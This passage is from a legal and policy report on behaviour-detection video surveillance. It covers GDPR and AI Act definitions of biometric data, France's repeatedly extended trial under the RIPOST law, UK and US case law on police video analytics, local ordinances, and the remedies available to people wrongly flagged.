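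Civil-society groups disagree. In March 2023, 38 organisations wrote to French deputies that software cannot detect suspicious events without analysing people's postures, gait, movements, gestures or appearance. They argued that isolating a person from the background in this way amounts to unique identification. La Quadrature du Net therefore says the 2023 law legalises biometric surveillance.

European data protection authorities have read the GDPR more narrowly. Their 2020 guidelines on video devices give the example of a shop that classifies customers by age and gender to choose advertisements. If the system does not create templates that single out each customer, the authorities do not apply the special rules for biometric data to its data. By that reasoning, those rules do not apply to data from a crowd counter or a zone alarm either.

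The organisations are right that the software has to distinguish one body from another. But a tracker that labels somebody "person 14" until they leave the picture cannot recognise them the next day. The organisations' argument is much stronger when software stores a person's gait or body shape and uses it to find them on another camera. A skeleton model could be used for either kind of tracking, so the legal answer should depend on what the operator stores and compares, not on whether the supplier calls the data anonymous.

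Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act does not include unique identification in its definition of biometric data. Movement data could therefore be biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. Some behaviour detectors would then fall under the AI Act's rules on emotions or on sorting people by ethnicity, but this would not ban behaviour detection in general.

### The right to object

Data protection law applies even to software without face recognition, because the data it processes are still personal even if they are not biometric. The Comité d'évaluation cites European case law under which a recorded image of a person is personal data if it makes them identifiable. It also cites a 2022 opinion of the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, that this remains true even if the operator anonymises or destroys the images almost at once.

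The GDPR often gives people a right to object to the use of their data, but this right is hard to exercise on a station platform. The software has to analyse a passenger to find out whether they objected, and recognising them reliably would require the kind of identification the operator promised to avoid.

For its trial, France removed the right to object by a decree of August 2023, as the GDPR allows national law to do under certain conditions. The authorised systems are lawful partly because passengers lack this right. Shops have no such decree, and the CNIL's general view is that they cannot use this kind of analysis if customers have no practical way to object.

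Passengers kept the right to ask for their data, but few used it. SNCF received 11 requests and granted three, which required staff to anonymise 24 video sequences. The others failed because the station was not in the trial or the person had not given enough information for staff to find them. RATP received three requests, all from people the software had not flagged, and Cannes received none.

To handle a request, staff may need new personal information from the person making it: the date, time and place, their clothing, a photograph and an identity document. Staff may then have to search the recordings by hand before the operator deletes them. RATP keeps its video for 24 hours, so a passenger would have to suspect a false alert and write in within a day.

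### France keeps extending its trial

Parliament has extended the French trial twice.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | A law authorised the trial until 31 March 2025 |
| 24 April 2025 | The Constitutional Council struck out an extension that parliament had put in a transport law |
| 5 February 2026 | Parliament adopted an extension to 31 December 2027 |
| 21 July 2026 | Parliament adopted a further extension to 31 December 2030 |
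| 14 August 2026 | The Constitutional Council upheld most of the July law |

The first successful extension was part of a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l’organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026). It revived a trial whose legal basis had expired almost a year earlier. The second was part of the RIPOST law, a broad package on public order.

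The article on algorithmic video, which contained the second extension, had disappeared from the bill (no. 2984) by the time the bill reached the full Assemblée nationale. The government proposed restoring it in *Amendement n°907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), and the deputies adopted the amendment. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports the Constitutional Council's decision, and Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026) confirms that the law was then published in the official journal.

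#### What the new law adds

The purpose is still to prevent terrorism and serious harm to people, but the law no longer limits the software to sports, leisure and cultural events. The final text of the bill, published by the Sénat, adds other events at particular risk, and buildings and places open to the public that the interior minister puts on a list. It also covers the surroundings of all these places.

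Authorisations can also last longer. An authorisation can last up to one month for an event and up to three months for a listed place that faces an exceptional risk, and the authorities can renew both. For a place at permanent risk, it lasts as long as the permit for the cameras themselves, which is normally five years in France.

La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) warns that three-month renewals could make the surveillance almost permanent. The adopted text goes further, because a place at permanent risk would not need renewals at all.

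*Amendement n°847*, proposed by a group of deputies (Ciotti, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues, 2026), would have explicitly included public roads in the list of places, but nobody moved it. The omission may matter little in practice, since the streets around a building on the list are part of its surroundings.

The government gave an international summit as an example of a political event the new law would cover. Some deputies had asked for demonstrations to be excluded, but the adopted article does not exclude them. A large march could qualify if the authorities considered it exposed to a serious risk, though the software could still look only for the permitted types of event.

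#### The arguments

The government says the wider trial will test the software in more varied and more frequent situations, as Senators Dumont and de La Gontrie had recommended. This addresses a weakness of the first trial, which took place mainly where many police were already present. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills, agreed that more time and more kinds of places would allow a better evaluation.

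Using the software in more places will not produce better evidence unless somebody measures its errors. The new article does not require operators to count missed events or compare results across groups of people, and it moves the deadline for the next evaluation report from 2027 to 2030. La Quadrature du Net also points out that it is unclear whether the evaluation committee will be reappointed or which companies will supply the software.

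The Conseil d'État found no constitutional obstacle. It noted that the new places could include some where people worship, demonstrate or express opinions, but relied on the ban on face recognition and the fixed list of events to protect them. Citing the CNIL, it added that if a place has no permanent risk, the minister should justify including that particular place instead of naming a general category. This could restrain the trial considerably if the minister follows it.

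Some senators want to go beyond a trial. A bill to make algorithmic video generally available reached the Sénat on 12 May 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Étapes de lecture* (2026). They argue in the bill that the software adds capacity to existing cameras and can detect behaviour, suspicious objects and crowd movements without biometric surveillance. This is a fair description of many event rules, but it assumes that software can detect behaviour without biometric surveillance, which is disputed.

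In a 2024 opinion, the CNCDH, an official body that advises the French state on human rights, criticised the spread of cameras without good evidence that they work. It also warned that people who feel watched in public may use their freedoms less. Software without face recognition still raises this concern, because a demonstrator can't tell from the street what the software behind a camera looks for.

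La Quadrature du Net calls the repeated extensions a "strategy of small steps" that prevents a real public debate. There was some debate, since the article dropped out of the bill for a time. But it has become hard to call the programme "experimental" when it will have lasted more than seven years, especially as the law widened it before anyone had evaluated the first extension.

French law still does not authorise video anomaly detection in shops. The deputy Paul Midy tried to add it to the RIPOST law, but a joint committee of both chambers dropped his amendment. A separate bill from the Assemblée nationale would let shops test the software against theft until 31 December 2027, if they comply with the GDPR and display notices for customers. La Quadrature du Net says shops are still installing such software on a large scale despite the lack of authorisation.

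### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law specifically on police use of behaviour detection. Forces rely on their general policing powers, within the limits of data protection, human rights and equality law.

In the leading case, which concerns face recognition, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully on Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner. The court found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

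The last finding matters most for anomaly detection because public bodies have a duty to consider equality whether or not they process biometric data. A police force buying a loitering detector therefore could not safely rely on the supplier's word that it is neutral. The duty requires reasonable enquiries but does not set a maximum difference between groups.

From December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office consulted on a new legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies. It proposed a single organisation to oversee police use, and asked whether the rules should also cover software that infers people's emotions or actions from their bodies and movements. If they don't, the police could need special authority to recognise a face but not to flag a person as aggressive.

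Some forces also take local advice. In 2019, West Midlands Police and its elected commissioner set up an ethics committee that reviews data projects and publishes its advice. Such a committee can ask about error rates before a project starts, which a court usually can't. But its advice is not binding, and it can review only projects that the force brings to it.

### The United States

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. If using video analytics counts as a "search", police generally need a warrant or a recognised exception. Otherwise, the amendment does not restrict it.

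#### Is watching the street a search?

The older cases favour the police. The Supreme Court allowed officers to look into a back garden from a plane at 1,000 feet, and to follow a car on public roads with a radio beeper. It reasoned that people cannot expect privacy in what anyone could see from a public place.

In *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson argues that these cases do not settle the question for video analytics. While an officer at a monitor only watches, the software also labels every person and object, matches them against learned patterns, and stores the results for police to search later. Ferguson considers this an active search process, even though it looks instantaneous.

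His second step relies on newer cases. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. The Court ruled on the narrow ground that police had physically attached a device to the car, but five justices indicated that long-term tracking can violate privacy even in public. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for a long record of a phone's locations. Ferguson argues that citywide video analytics creates a similar record and should therefore count as a search.

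The argument fits a system that can reconstruct someone's movements over weeks. It is weaker for a detector that sends an alert about a closed zone and stores nothing else. If courts adopted Ferguson's view, cities might keep the live alerts and limit the searchable archive, which would reduce tracking but not false alerts.

Two federal appeals courts reached different results on police video surveillance in 2021, though neither case concerned an anomaly detector. A court in Chicago allowed police to watch a man's home with fixed cameras for about 18 months without a warrant, but expressed unease about where such technology was heading. Another court ruled against Baltimore's programme of filming the city from planes because police could use the footage to reconstruct people's movements.

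#### Can an alert justify a stop?

An American police officer may briefly stop someone on "reasonable suspicion", which requires specific facts that the officer can state. The Supreme Court has never expressed this standard as a percentage, so no set level of precision makes an alert sufficient for a stop.

The closest legal comparison for an alert may be an anonymous tip. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Officers found the gun, but the Supreme Court ruled the search illegal because they had no evidence beforehand that the caller knew about a hidden weapon. An alert labeled only "suspicious person" has the same defect. A court can at least judge the software by its record at that site, if that record is known, which is rarely possible with an anonymous caller.

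An officer who checks the footage can add facts of their own. If they see someone climb a fence into a rail yard, their suspicion is based on what they saw, and the software only directed them to the scene. But when the footage shows a man standing beside a bicycle, the alert adds little except the impression that something is wrong. Language models also differ in which videos they classify as showing a crime, so the grounds for a stop could depend on which model the city bought.

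Police may act on an alert that reviewers have already cancelled, as they did at Kenwood High School. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man on a warrant that another county had withdrawn months earlier without updating its computer. The Court let prosecutors use the drugs and gun that the officers found, because the mistake was an isolated act of carelessness. Police might make the same argument about a cancelled alert. Excluding evidence would not help someone like Taki Allen anyway, because he was carrying nothing illegal.

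#### Local ordinances

There is no general law on video analytics. Some local laws do apply to real-time crime centers, the police hubs that bring together cameras and other sensors, although Ferguson writes that no federal, state or local law regulates them. Seattle requires its council to approve new surveillance technology after a public report on its effects, and the council approved a crime center and more cameras under this procedure in 2024.

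More than 20 American cities and counties have ordinances of this kind. Unlike a ban on face recognition, they can cover a new type of product before it has a name. They are also easy to weaken. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters passed a measure that lets police try new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy for approval.

New Orleans shows what can happen without active checks. Its ordinance limited police use of face recognition to searches for specific suspects in serious cases. In May 2025, the Washington Post reported that officers had received live face recognition alerts from a private camera network for two years. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the report. The ordinance required police to report their use of the technology to the council, but journalists uncovered the practice.

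### Which remedies have anyone enforced?

Regulators, courts and campaigners have proposed six main remedies. Each has been used somewhere, but rarely in a way that would help someone the software wrongly flagged.

| Remedy | Example of use | Main weakness so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | A French court ruled Moirans's software illegal in 2025 | Other towns and many shops kept similar products |
| Prior authorisation | French prefects had to approve each use in the trial | Approval can come too late for anyone to challenge it |
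| Purpose limit | SNCF and RATP cancelled searches by clothing | People outside cannot see the settings |
| Public register | French prefects publish their authorisations | The EU's register of high-risk AI keeps police entries secret |
| Independent audit | The French committee visited sites and published its findings | It could not make operators test for missed events |
| Redress | SNCF gave three people their footage | Most people never learn that the software flagged them |

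Bans are the simplest rules to understand, but someone has to bring a case to enforce them. The case against Moirans took more than three years and covered only one small town. The Greek data protection authority acted faster, but its fine did not concern the behaviour analysis itself. A regulator that inspected installations on its own initiative would help more than another ban that depends on a campaign group to find each violation.

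Prior authorisation is useful because someone must justify the system before it watches anyone, but it is less useful if the authorisation is published late. On 25 July 2024, the day before the Olympic opening ceremony, the Paris police chief signed the authorisation for the start of the Games, but the police published it five days later. The Comité d'évaluation accepted that the delay was an administrative failure, and concluded that it had made going to court harder. A rule that no authorisation takes effect until it is published, except in emergencies, would prevent this with little extra work.

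Purpose limits worked better in the trial than critics expected. The committee found no use beyond the legal framework, and RATP declined to test crowd detection with its own staff in a closed station because it was unsure whether the law allowed it. But the limits are flexible because they depend on why an operator chose a camera. A camera installed to prevent terrorism may lawfully lead guards to a graffiti writer in a closed zone, but choosing the same camera to catch graffiti writers would be misuse. An auditor would need the operator's written reasons for each camera to tell these cases apart.

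A public register would make the other remedies easier to use. It could list the place, the supplier, the events the system is allowed to flag, the test results and the date permission ends. Police may have good reasons to withhold a camera's exact position, but these don't justify hiding that a town uses behaviour detection or how often it is wrong.

Redress is the least developed remedy. The trespasser in the French railway tunnel may never have learned of the alert, because the official report left it out. The law could require police to record every alert that leads to a stop, tell the person about it and keep the clip until the deadline for a complaint. Police would then keep some footage longer than RATP's 24 hours, but only footage of people they had already stopped.

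It is harder to help people whom an operator watches on a screen before dismissing the alert. Notifying a homeless man that the software mistook him for luggage would require finding out who he is, which would intrude on his privacy more than the original mistake did. A duty on the operator to count such errors and switch off a detector that keeps making them would help him more than a right to complain.

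The students from Baltimore County may obtain one of the first rulings on who is responsible when a false alert leads to someone being handcuffed. The schools, the police and the supplier can each blame one another. A law that made the operator responsible for the whole process would spare injured people from having to work out which part of it failed.
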